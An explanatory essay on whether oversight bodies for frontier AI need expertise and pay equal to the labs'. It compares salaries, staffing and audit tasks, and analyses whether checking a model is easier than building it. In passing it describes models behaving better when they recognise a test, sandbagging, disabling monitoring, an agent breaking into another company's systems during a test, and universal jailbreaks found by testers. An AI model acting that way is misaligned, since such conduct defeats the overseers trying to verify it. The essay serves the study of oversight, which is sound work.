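# Whether independent oversight of frontier AI needs expertise and pay equal to the labs'

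## The argument, the overseers and the pay gap

Independent oversight of frontier AI means that people outside the companies building the most capable AI models examine those models and the companies' conduct. These companies, called frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Overseers ask, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it stays under its operators' control, and whether the lab has kept its published safety commitments. The public bodies that do this are new. Britain set up its testing institute in 2023, and the European Union opened its AI Office in 2024.

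Oversight bodies come in several kinds. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can fine companies that break them. The AI Security Institute in London (UK AISI) and CAISSI, a centre in the US Commerce Department called CAISI until autumn 2026, are state institutes that test models but have no statute of their own to enforce. METR, a non-profit in California, is a private evaluator, an organisation that tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An auditor checks a lab's claims and practices against a standard and reports how far others can rely on them.

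All of these bodies compete with the labs for the same people, and the labs pay more. Some critics conclude that the overseers cannot do their job.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Scrutiny of a frontier model takes people who understand how labs make and test such models.
2. Few people have that understanding, and most of them work at the labs.
3. They go where the pay is highest.
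4. Oversight bodies pay much less than the labs, so they lack these people.
5. Their scrutiny therefore fails.

People usually make the argument in pieces. An early piece appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by contributors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper warned that when a regulator has too little expertise, information asymmetries are more likely to lead to regulatory capture and weaken enforcement. An information asymmetry here means that the lab knows things about its models that the overseer does not. Regulatory capture happens when an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. An official who cannot judge a test result has to ask what it means, and the people best placed to answer work for the company that ran the test. After enough of these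 conversations, the regulator can come to share the company's view of which risks matter, even if nobody has acted in bad faith.

Anderljung and colleagues set a similar standard for outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). Both need enough experience with the latest models to use sound judgement in elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do in a test. They also need access, money and time, because a shallow audit can give false assurance. This makes step 5 worse than it first looks, since an inadequate examination can leave the public more confident than no examination would.

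David Krueger, an AI researcher, in effect accepted steps 2 to 4 but resisted step 5 in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, which openparliament.ca reproduces. When asked how government could reach technical competence similar to the companies', he said it would be very difficult. He said the labs have much more talent partly because investors' money lets them pay much higher salaries, and that correcting the imbalance would take a long time. But he did not conclude that oversight is hopeless in the meantime. He put accountability and tougher regulation first, and called a lack of transparency one of the main problems. He said that about five years earlier the labs had published most of their research, so outsiders shared an understanding of how the most advanced systems worked and could audit them better. He wanted independent experts to see the training data, the training methods,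 the safeguards and the monitoring of use.

The complaint in Brussels is more directly about money. In Transformer's September 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who played a key role in the AI Act, said that the office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector, but "they don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. In the same article, Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, defended step 1. He argued that someone who sets a compute threshold (an amount of computing power above which legal duties apply) needs to understand training and deployment in detail, or the rule will target the wrong things.

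Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, only partly belongs in this group. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, complained that the AI Office had about 85 staff, of whom about 30 worked on the Act, while Britain had over 150 people at its institute and no law to implement. His article concerns headcount, so hiring enough extra people at existing salaries would have met his objection, but doubling every salary would not. He was still unhappy by autumn 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Voss called enforcement "not on the level" he would like and said the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing developments.

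Some dispute step 1, arguing that checking a model, or a lab's claims about it, is easier than building the model. Others dispute step 3, pointing out that people also work for a mission. UK AISI's recruiters appeal to this when they offer research free of product pressure and influence over how governments handle AI. A third group accepts that an overseer will have few experts on its own staff but argues that it can borrow expertise through contractors, outside auditors or secondees (people whom another employer lends for a fixed time). The last reply is that a regulator with the legal power to demand documents, answers and access makes the lab's own experts do part of the explaining.

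Step 3 is too strong as a universal rule. Transformer names Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind for UK AISI, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. The EU AI Office, which is at the bottom of the pay table, hired Simon Möller from Google. UK AISI reports on its website that it has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Step 3 holds up reasonably well as a tendency, though. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface told Transformer that sought-after European AI experts often move to the United States for higher pay, and at least two AI Office staff moved to the better-paid UK AISI in 2025. Two people are a small sample, and the jobs differ in more than salary. Still, the defensible version of step 4 is that low-paying bodies get fewer of these people than they want and have trouble keeping them. Step 5 does not follow from that alone, because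 it also depends on how many such people a given task takes.

### Three demands that are easy to confuse

A person who says that overseers need to "match" the labs could mean any of three things.

Expertise parity means that an overseer's staff are as skilled as the lab's in the subject under review. Pay parity means paying overseers about what a lab would pay them, including equity (company shares), which makes up a large part of many lab pay packages. Sufficient expertise means having the skill a given oversight task needs, which may be less than the lab's or of a different kind.

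Equal pay, equal expertise and sufficient expertise don't always go together. An oversight body that matched the labs' salaries could still lack expertise if its rules stopped it from hiring the right candidates. With modest salaries, a body could still match the labs' expertise in one narrow field by persuading two or three excellent scientists to join. How much expertise is sufficient depends on the task. A careful lawyer can check whether a lab published a report by the date it promised without knowing how to train a model. Judging whether the lab's testers got the most out of a model is harder and may require expertise close to the lab's own.

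Oversight needs sufficient expertise by definition. Matching the labs' expertise matters only for tasks that require nothing less, and matching their pay matters only if an overseer can't get the people it needs any other way. Anderljung and colleagues asked for regulators with sufficient expertise, Krueger answered a question about expertise parity, and McNamara was talking about pay.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) use another standard in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of how the AI Act applies to AI systems that act on their own. They accept that the AI Office cannot match private pay, but fault it for failing to reach basic parity with peer public institutions, meaning UK AISI. That standard would cost much less to meet than parity with the labs.

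Hiring alone would not remove the information asymmetry. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points to decisions that shape a model's safety but that labs do not have to disclose as decisions: what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive, and when to stop testing. Even an excellent engineer could not reliably tell from the finished test report why the lab stopped testing when it did. Access to internal records such as test logs would help with that in a way that higher salaries would not, but those records would be of little use to an office where nobody could read them.

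### What the overseers pay

The best starting point on pay is Gardhouse and colleagues' comparison of base salaries for technical staff. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 job notice for technical roles, is more detailed for UK AISI. The staff count for the EU office comes from a parliamentary reply covered by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The American budget comes from an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

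| Body | Technical pay per year | What the pay figure covers | Staff | Budget | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 | Base salary, senior roles; very low tax; no equity | Over 140, about 40 of them in the safety unit (2026) | €46.5m ($55m), early funding | Gardhouse and colleagues; Pisonero Hernández; Transformer |
| UK AISI | £65,000–145,000 | Most offers, junior to senior; base plus technical allowance, before tax; pension contribution extra; no equity | About 250 (August 2025); over 100 technical (2026) | £100m at the start; now about $80m a year | AI Security Institute; Transformer; AI Security Institute; ABC News |
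| CAISSI | No comparable figure | – | No comparable figure | $10m a year | ABC News |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 | Advertised salary, technical roles; no equity | 30 | – | Gardhouse and colleagues |
| Labs' European offices | $241,000–422,000, some roles above $724,000 | Base salary, senior roles, before tax; equity extra | – | – | Gardhouse and colleagues |

Gardhouse and colleagues took the AI Office's salary range from the Commission's official grades. Their range for the labs is a decent estimate based on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, two websites that collect salary reports, filtered for European offices (mainly London, Dublin and Munich). METR is in California, where lab salaries are generally higher than in Europe, so the overlap in the table makes METR's pay look somewhat more competitive with the labs' than it is.

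Even so, the size of the gap in base pay depends on the overseer. The lowest salary in the labs' range is more than twice the highest AI Office salary. METR's range overlaps with the labs', and most of the pay difference between an evaluator there and a counterpart at a lab comes from equity, which can be substantial. According to Transformer, pay packages for technical workers at the top companies easily reach seven figures, and in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars.

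The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sits in between. It splits each salary into a base and a technical allowance. The top advertised level, £145,000, has a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The lowest, £65,000 to £75,000, has a base of £39,850. The allowance therefore makes up roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the salary, and these roles fall outside the civil service pay framework for digital and data specialists. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base, but none of the allowance, into a pension. For someone on £145,000 that comes to about £21,600, or 15 per cent of salary, which is still generous but about half the headline rate.

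At $1.35 to the pound, the rate implied by Transformer's budget figures, £145,000 is about $196,000. The pension contribution brings the package to about $225,000, which is less than the lowest lab salary in the comparison, even before counting the lab's own pension contribution or any shares. Gardhouse and colleagues give a narrower range of $126,000 to $175,000 for senior technical roles at UK AISI. That is about £93,000 to £130,000, which falls in the middle and upper levels of the job notice, so the two sources are consistent.

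Lower taxes for EU staff narrow the European pay gap but don't close it. Transformer, which found AI Office job postings at $55,000 to $120,000, reports that EU staff owe minimal tax. An AI Office specialist at the top of the Gardhouse range who paid no tax would keep the full $109,000. The lowest-paid senior employee at a London lab, on $241,000, would keep around $144,000 after losing about 40 per cent to income tax and national insurance. That is still about a third more than the specialist would take home.

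The overseers also pay policy and legal staff less than the labs do. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the labs' European offices pay these staff about $199,000 to $290,000. UK AISI pays policy staff $49,000 to $74,000 and lawyers $58,000 to $101,000, well below its engineers, who earn a premium for scarce technical skills. The AI Office, which uses the Commission's ordinary grades, pays policy and legal officers $52,000 to $109,000, the same range it offers technical experts.

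### How many people they have

About 40 is a fair figure for the 2026 staff of the EU safety unit, the part of the AI Office that deals with the most advanced models, though reports differ slightly. Pisonero Hernández reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said in a parliamentary reply before August 2026 that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 on 28 July, days before the office's enforcement powers began. Uuk summarises a New York Times report of 27 September that put it at about 40. The difference of four or five people could come from departures or from whether a count includes temporary staff, and it is too small to show that the unit was growing or shrinking.

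Larger staff numbers in the press refer to other things. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people at the start of August, but that covers the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together. The same article mentions about 40 more posts across the two units during 2027. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is expanding by 38 people. These are very probably the same posts, so adding them to the 2026 total would probably count people who had not yet started.

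If the Commission fills all the new posts, the two units will have about 110 people. Voss wanted over 200 in those units by the end of 2025. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the independent experts who led the drafting of the voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models proposed 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole implementation team. In its draft law, Germany planned 100 full-time posts for its national authority alone.

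Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the AI Office with METR, which employs 30 people and focuses almost entirely on the risks of models acting autonomously. They argue that if that one subject keeps 30 people busy, the office seems understaffed for the full range of risks. The comparison is loose, since METR also develops new test methods and a regulator can require the lab to run many of the tests. But it still gives some reason to think 40 people are too few for a unit that must cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

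UK AISI is the largest of the public bodies with a known headcount. According to Transformer, it had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Its technical staff has since grown to more than 100. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's, and ABC News reports that CAISSI has lost staff and has no permanent leader. If it spent its whole budget on salaries of $241,000, the bottom of the labs' European range, it could employ 41 people and would have nothing left for computers.

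## Working out which oversight tasks need frontier expertise

How much the pay gap hurts an oversight body depends on how many of its jobs need people the labs also want. Oversight involves at least seven tasks, most of which use skills that are common outside the labs.

The last column of the table shows whether a team needs someone who has worked on training a frontier model, which nearly always means a current or former lab employee. People who have tested models, or retrained smaller ones that anyone can download, are much easier to find. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that graduate students, postdocs and professors already have many of the technical skills that audits require.

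| Task | What the overseer does | Main skills | Frontier training experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules and thresholds | Decides which models and which conduct a legal duty covers | Law, machine learning, statistics | Yes, one or two people |
| Reading safety frameworks and other documents | Compares a lab's written policies with the law and with what the lab did | Compliance auditing, law, security, some machine learning | No |
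| Running capability tests | Finds out what a model can do | Machine learning, biology, cybersecurity, statistics | Useful for the deepest tests |
| Testing safeguards against misuse | Tries to get dangerous help past a lab's protections | Cybersecurity, machine learning, biology | No |
| Judging a safety case about alignment | Decides whether the evidence shows that a model will behave as intended | Machine-learning research, statistics, safety engineering | Yes |
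| Investigating an incident | Works out what happened, why, and whether the lab had to report it | Investigation, computer forensics, law, machine learning | Only if the cause may lie in training |
| Bringing an enforcement case | Proves that a lab broke a rule | Law, investigation | No, though a disputed case may need an expert witness |

The answers in that column are judgements about what each task involves.

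### Writing rules and reading documents

Harry Law's argument that people who set compute thresholds need to understand training is strongest here. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a legal article, calls these thresholds one of the best available ways to pick out potentially high-risk models for further scrutiny. But computing power is only a stand-in for danger. It works well while labs improve their models mainly through bigger training runs, but less well when gains come from elsewhere, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Someone who has worked on training will probably notice such a shift early. In a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, Moritz von Knebel suggests more generally that some new risks may be foreseeable only to people close to frontier development.

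Newer proposals are even harder to draft. Some would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica (2026) asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* whether such a ban would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. A drafter who doesn't know which of these things labs do every day could easily ban routine software work, or nothing at all. But a regulator writes this definition once and revises it occasionally. One or two people who know training well can advise on it, and lawyers can do most of the rest.

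Reading documents is steadier work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a lab's account of which dangers it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. An official can check whether the framework covers what the law requires, then ask for records showing that the lab followed it. Brundage and colleagues say the reader also needs to know who is responsible for what, how the lab produced its documents and what incentives the writers had, which are much the same things a good financial auditor asks about.

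A reader who knows no machine learning can miss some problems, though. Martino Lena gives an example from the safety report OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a task during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, because it risks overstating what the model can do. A lab that counted refusals as failures could report a reassuringly low score for a very capable model, and a lawyer might not see what was wrong. One engineer on the reading team who had run such tests would probably catch it.

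### Testing models and judging safety cases

A capability test starts with a particular threat, such as a novice trying to make a dangerous virus. Biologists choose tasks that the novice would find difficult. Engineers give the model suitable tools and try different prompts and settings, because a model looks weaker than it is when testers skip this work. A statistician works out how many attempts the team needs to trust a difference in scores.

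*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) observes that no single team has all of this expertise. It adds that knowledge of how to counter biological weapons may exist in only a few government bodies, which makes specialists hard to hire. The labs' salaries are only part of the problem in recruiting them, and a state institute that can borrow staff from a defence laboratory may even have an advantage over the labs.

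The engineers need recent practice in elicitation, and the labs want to hire the same people. Most tests don't require them to have trained a frontier model, but training experience helps when they retrain a model to remove its refusals or examine its internal workings.

Safeguard testing is closer to ordinary security work. Someone attacking a lab's misuse protections looks for small weaknesses and combines them, as a penetration tester does when a company pays them to break into its own systems. The team also needs a software engineer to check that the tested version matches the public one, because a new tool or a looser filter can change the result.

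In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes the long negotiations before the US government accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate the strengths and limits of its classifiers, the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests. An overseer with its own red-teamers can check such an explanation by attacking the filters; otherwise it has to decide how far to trust the company's demonstration.

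Frontier experience matters most in judging a safety case about alignment, which is a structured argument that a model will behave as its developers intend. The evidence may include tests of the model's behaviour and monitoring of the reasoning it writes out as it works. But a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The reviewer has to ask how the lab trained the model, and whether that training could have produced good test results without good behaviour. A researcher who has seen training go wrong in this way will know much better which records to request.

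OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much can depend on this judgement. Martino Lena reports that the company found the model's reasoning harder to monitor, and the monitoring less reliable, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Lena argues that extra evaluators would not automatically solve the problem, because part of it is a value judgement. The final decision is a value judgement, but an official who has to decide whether a risk is acceptable first needs a decent estimate of it, and estimating alignment risk takes specialist researchers. Safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power can help too, since those industries already use safety cases and their engineers know how a convincing argument can rest on one bad assumption.

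### Investigations and enforcement

Much oversight work is ordinary investigation, which is the best argument against requiring frontier experts for all of it. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a test. The investigator secures the logs, traces which systems the agent reached, interviews the staff on duty and finds out when managers knew. Computer forensics and patience matter more for this work than knowing how to train a model. If the investigator finds signs in the logs that training rewarded the agent for cheating, a training expert can join for that part of the inquiry.

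Whether the lab had to report the event is a legal question. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses what counts as a "serious cybersecurity breach" under the European rules. Guidelines extend the term to breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. EU case law requires considering a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording, so an engineer who fully understood the breach could still be wrong about whether the lab had to report it.

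Anderljung, Smith and their co-authors write that tobacco companies held data showing their products were harmful and concealed it for about fifty years. An investigator with access to the companies' files would not have needed to know how to make cigarettes to find it. Finding a bad test result that an AI lab has hidden is a similar task, although the investigator does need to know that such a test probably exists and what its records would look like.

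Enforcement usually needs even less frontier knowledge. Lawyers have to show what the rule required, what the lab did and what it knew at the time. Documents and witnesses will usually establish this, unless the charge is that the lab's tests were too weak. In that case, the lab can have its best scientists defend the tests, and the overseer needs someone who can answer them, though perhaps for only a few weeks.

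### What other industries employ

Other regulators have faced a version of this staffing problem for decades. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American: aircraft certification, medical devices, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, on the power grid and at defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

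For each regime, the researchers asked who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They then rated how harmful and uncertain the risks are, how costly it is to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is, and measured how far a few companies dominate the market. Government bodies tend to do more of the auditing where these ratings are high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors do most of it for radio devices and company accounts, where the ratings are lower. The researchers did not measure whether the regimes work well.

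Stein and colleagues estimate that technical specialists make up over 70 per cent of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They explain that FDA staff assess complex products directly. A body that supervises private auditors can employ more generalists, because it mainly judges whether the auditors are competent and followed a sound procedure. Two of the supervising bodies fit this pattern well. The researchers estimate that technical staff make up less than 20 per cent of those overseeing credit ratings and 20 to 40 per cent of those overseeing radio devices.

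The figures are rougher than they look. The FDA estimate is based on a careers page that listed only technical job categories, not on a count of employees. The aviation estimate, about 86 per cent, is better because it uses the regulator's own staff numbers by category. The rule about generalists also has exceptions. Stein and colleagues place the overseers of company accounts and power-grid cybersecurity in the 70 to 90 per cent range, even though outside parties do much of the auditing in both fields. Supervising auditors seems to take fewer people, but they may still need to be specialists.

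The study is decent evidence that an AI overseer that tests models itself should hire mostly technical staff. It doesn't show that those staff need expertise equal to the labs', or that they must have worked for the companies they oversee. An FDA scientist counts as a technical specialist whether or not she ever designed a medical device.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could handle governance checks, most security checks and standard benchmarks under public supervision. Stein's team also asked 11 specialists from labs, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people it would take to audit one model if the risks were high. The specialists estimated that reviewing the governance documents would take one person a week or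 two, and that running automated benchmarks would take one to three people for a week. Expert attempts to draw out dangerous capabilities would take 10 to 100 people for a month. The sample is small and the last range is wide, but expert testing clearly needs far more staff than document review.

### How the expertise rises with the level of assurance

An overseer also has to decide how sure it wants to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show the public how much confidence an audit deserves.

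| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model from outside, plus some internal information | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment | One organisation or small team |
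| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, logs, records and staff | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | A lead auditor, often with specialist subcontractors |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several auditors and specialist teams |
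| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; inspection of hardware and facilities as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several independent teams, probably with government involvement |

At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests and interview key staff, but they mostly accept the company's statements without verifying them. Good test engineers and a few subject experts can do this work without having trained a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

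AAL-2 audits are considerably more demanding. Auditors repeat some of the lab's own tests to see whether they get the same results. They also check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and this may require examining the model's internals. This work requires people roughly as good as the lab's own testers. Auditors also have to find out whether staff followed the release procedure, which takes careful interviewers.

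AAL-3 adds research into how the models work internally and a running account of the lab's computing power. Experience training models helps with this accounting, because an auditor looking for a hidden training run must know how much computing power the declared work should have used. Much of the extra expertise needed at AAL-4 is in other fields, because its methods include keeping cryptographic records that reveal tampering and destroying sample chips to check for altered hardware. People with these skills may never have trained a language model, and chip companies want them as much as AI labs do.

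Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. An oversight body hiring today should therefore plan mainly for the first two levels.

They disagree with Stein and colleagues about who should do the work. They want private organisations to carry out most audits while public authorities set standards and supervise, partly because governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts. A regulator could then manage with fewer technical staff, but the auditors would still have to compete with the labs for theirs. The auditors' conflicts of interest would also become a central concern.

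### A 40-person unit

The illustrative allocation below is for a unit of 40 people, about the size of the EU AI Office's safety unit in 2026, that does some of every task. The last column shows the number of posts for which a good candidate's main alternative would probably be a job at a frontier lab.

| Task | Posts | Who fills them | Lab is the main rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and thresholds | 4 | 2 lawyers, 1 training expert, 1 statistician | 1 |
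| Frameworks and documents | 6 | 2 compliance auditors, 2 lawyers, 1 security specialist, 1 machine-learning engineer | 1 |
| Capability tests | 11 | 5 machine-learning engineers, 2 biologists, 2 security specialists, 1 statistician, 1 psychologist | 5 |
| Safeguard tests | 6 | 2 machine-learning engineers, 2 security specialists, 1 biologist, 1 fraud investigator | 2 |
| Alignment safety cases | 4 | 3 alignment researchers, 1 safety engineer | 3 |
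| Incidents | 5 | 2 investigators, 2 computer-forensics specialists, 1 machine-learning engineer | 1 |
| Enforcement | 4 | 3 lawyers, 1 investigator | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | | **13** |

On this allocation, the labs are the main competitor for staff in 13 of the 40 posts, about a third of the unit. Perhaps three of those need someone who has worked on training a frontier model: the expert on the rules team and two of the alignment researchers, who could also help with incidents. Scientists, engineers and other technical specialists fill 27 of the 40 posts, or 68 per cent, which is close to the FDA estimate. A unit can therefore be heavily technical without competing with the labs for most of its staff.

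The count of 13 depends on debatable choices. Labs also hire security specialists, and if labs were the main competitor for all seven security and forensics posts, the total would rise to 20. If the unit instead paid outside evaluators to run most tests and kept only three of its seven test engineers to supervise them, the total would fall to nine. A unit that handled only documents and enforcement would need almost no one from the labs.

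Under this allocation, the unit is also short of staff, which better pay for those 13 posts would not fix. It has 17 people for capability and safeguard tests combined. According to the estimates Stein and colleagues collected, that is enough for the low end of expert testing on one model at a time. If two labs released major models in the same month, the unit would have to choose between them or rely on someone else's tests.

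## Testing whether checking a model is easier than building it

A 40-person unit could manage with few frontier specialists if examining a model took much less skill than building one. People who reject step 1 of the argument claim that finding out whether a statement about a model is true takes an overseer less skill and effort than the lab needed to build the model.

Even if checking a model is easier than building it, that may not help an overseer much. Suppose a lab put 1,000 person-years into a model and a proper check takes one per cent of that. The check would still occupy ten people for a year, a quarter of a 40-person oversight unit. The effort needed, relative to building the model, also varies enormously with the claim being checked. An overseer can often show with little effort that a model has a dangerous flaw, but showing that it has none may be harder than building it was.

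### Why some answers are easy to check

The idea comes from mathematics and computing. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a standard example. Someone multiplies two primes of 1,000 digits each and publishes the product. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second by multiplying them. Internet security depends on this difference. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds sudoku and crosswords, which take a long time to solve and almost no time to check.

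In computer science, NP is the class of problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If P does not equal NP, as conjectured, some of these problems have no quick method of solution, so finding the answer is harder than checking it.

The definition of NP covers only "yes" answers. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution. To prove that a misprinted sudoku has no solution, the checker may have to rule out every way of filling it in. Theorists have a separate class, co-NP, for problems whose "no" answers come with short evidence.

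Statements about AI models divide in much the same way. A transcript can prove that a model will help a novice with a dangerous task. No single transcript can prove that no user can ever get such help, which is like claiming that a puzzle has no solution.

In another example, Wei writes that a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while checking that the site works properly is quick. That is true if "works" means that the photos load, but a quick look at the site is nearly worthless for checking that nobody can steal users' passwords.

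### Claims that one result can settle

If a lab claims that its safeguards stop every request of a certain kind, one repeatable attack proves the claim false, and an official can confirm the attack without having the skill to discover it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, makes this point about software in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are not good at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but they can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once another person or an AI model points it out. An oversight body can therefore use discoveries by university researchers, rival labs or a lab's own staff, and needs only enough skill to confirm them.

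UK AISI's testing of safeguards is good evidence of what a public body can do in checking models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, including universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's protections across a range of harmful requests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release.

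UK AISI's technical staff generally earn less than they could at a lab, yet they got past the protections of every system they tested. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say that the institute brought top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries, so we can infer little from its results about what an average team would achieve. The results are good evidence that oversight doesn't need equal pay, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't need equal expertise.

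Time is a more serious limit. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break their safeguards for certain kinds of malicious request. At that ratio, if an attack on the weaker model took half a day, one on the stronger model would take 20 working days, about a month's work for one of the six people on the illustrative unit's safeguards team. Failed attacks also become harder to interpret as attacks take longer, because a team that gives up after two weeks doesn't know whether the safeguards are sound or whether it would have broken them with another week's work.

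Access could become a limit too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the labs' goodwill.

An overseer can also re-run a test to check a reported score. Suppose a lab reports that its model completed 40 per cent of 200 hacking tasks, and the overseer gets 52 per cent with the same model, tasks and settings. If the results are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in 60, so the lab would need to explain the difference. A competent engineer and a statistician can do this work, but it shows only whether the score is accurate, not whether the test was well chosen.

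An overseer can refute a claim or re-run a score only if the lab has said something specific enough to be wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks labs seldom do this for the most serious risks. She finds their claims about losing control of AI too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. One bad transcript can't refute the claim that a risk is low, but a few hundred runs could refute the claim that a model disables its monitoring in fewer than one per cent of runs of a named test. An overseer that can tell labs how to word their claims would therefore make its own work easier without hiring anyone.

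Cotra would put less effort into verifying existing claims. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence about the risk by forming hypotheses and finding inventive ways to test them. If she is right, much of what people call checking is research, and the sudoku comparison doesn't apply to it.

### Claims that something is absent

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that checking a solution is not generally easier than finding one. He says people take the intuition that it is from NP, a class of problems that theorists defined by how easy they are to check. The intuition therefore supports only a much weaker claim about problems that are easy to check.

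He then gives a case where checking can be harder than building. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

A commenter replied that a checker doesn't have to deal with every possible program. If someone submits one that is too tangled to follow, the checker can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops. Another example from the same discussion shows how the maker can make checking easier. Multiplying two primes to make a semiprime is quick, while confirming that a large number is a semiprime generally means factoring it. But the maker already knows the two primes, so the check is also quick if the maker supplies them.

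In oversight, sending the work back means putting the burden of proof on the lab. The regulator reads the lab's safety case and withholds approval if the case is too weak or too hard to understand, rather than trying to discover for itself whether the model is safe. This is the most convincing form of the reply to step 1, because finding a hole in an argument takes less skill than constructing a sound one.

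The maker of a semiprime has its two prime factors, but a lab may have nothing comparable to hand over. Cotra writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A regulator that insisted on proof would have to refuse every frontier model. If it accepts weaker evidence, specialists have to judge how much is enough.

The commenter who proposed sending programs back also pointed to everyday experience. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it. The other side replied that reviewers and fraud investigators can miss things without disastrous results, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper if overlooking an error carried a death sentence. The commenter accepted that investigators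 miss some fraud, but thought a meaningful chance of catching it was enough for the purpose of handing work over to AI.

How much this matters depends on the overseer's goal. An overseer trying to deter labs from misreporting their test results can miss some cases, as long as it catches a fair share and the penalties are heavy. Catching a fair share isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe, because a single missed case may be the catastrophe. The argument that checking is easier than building is therefore much better suited to enforcement than to deciding whether a new model is safe to release.

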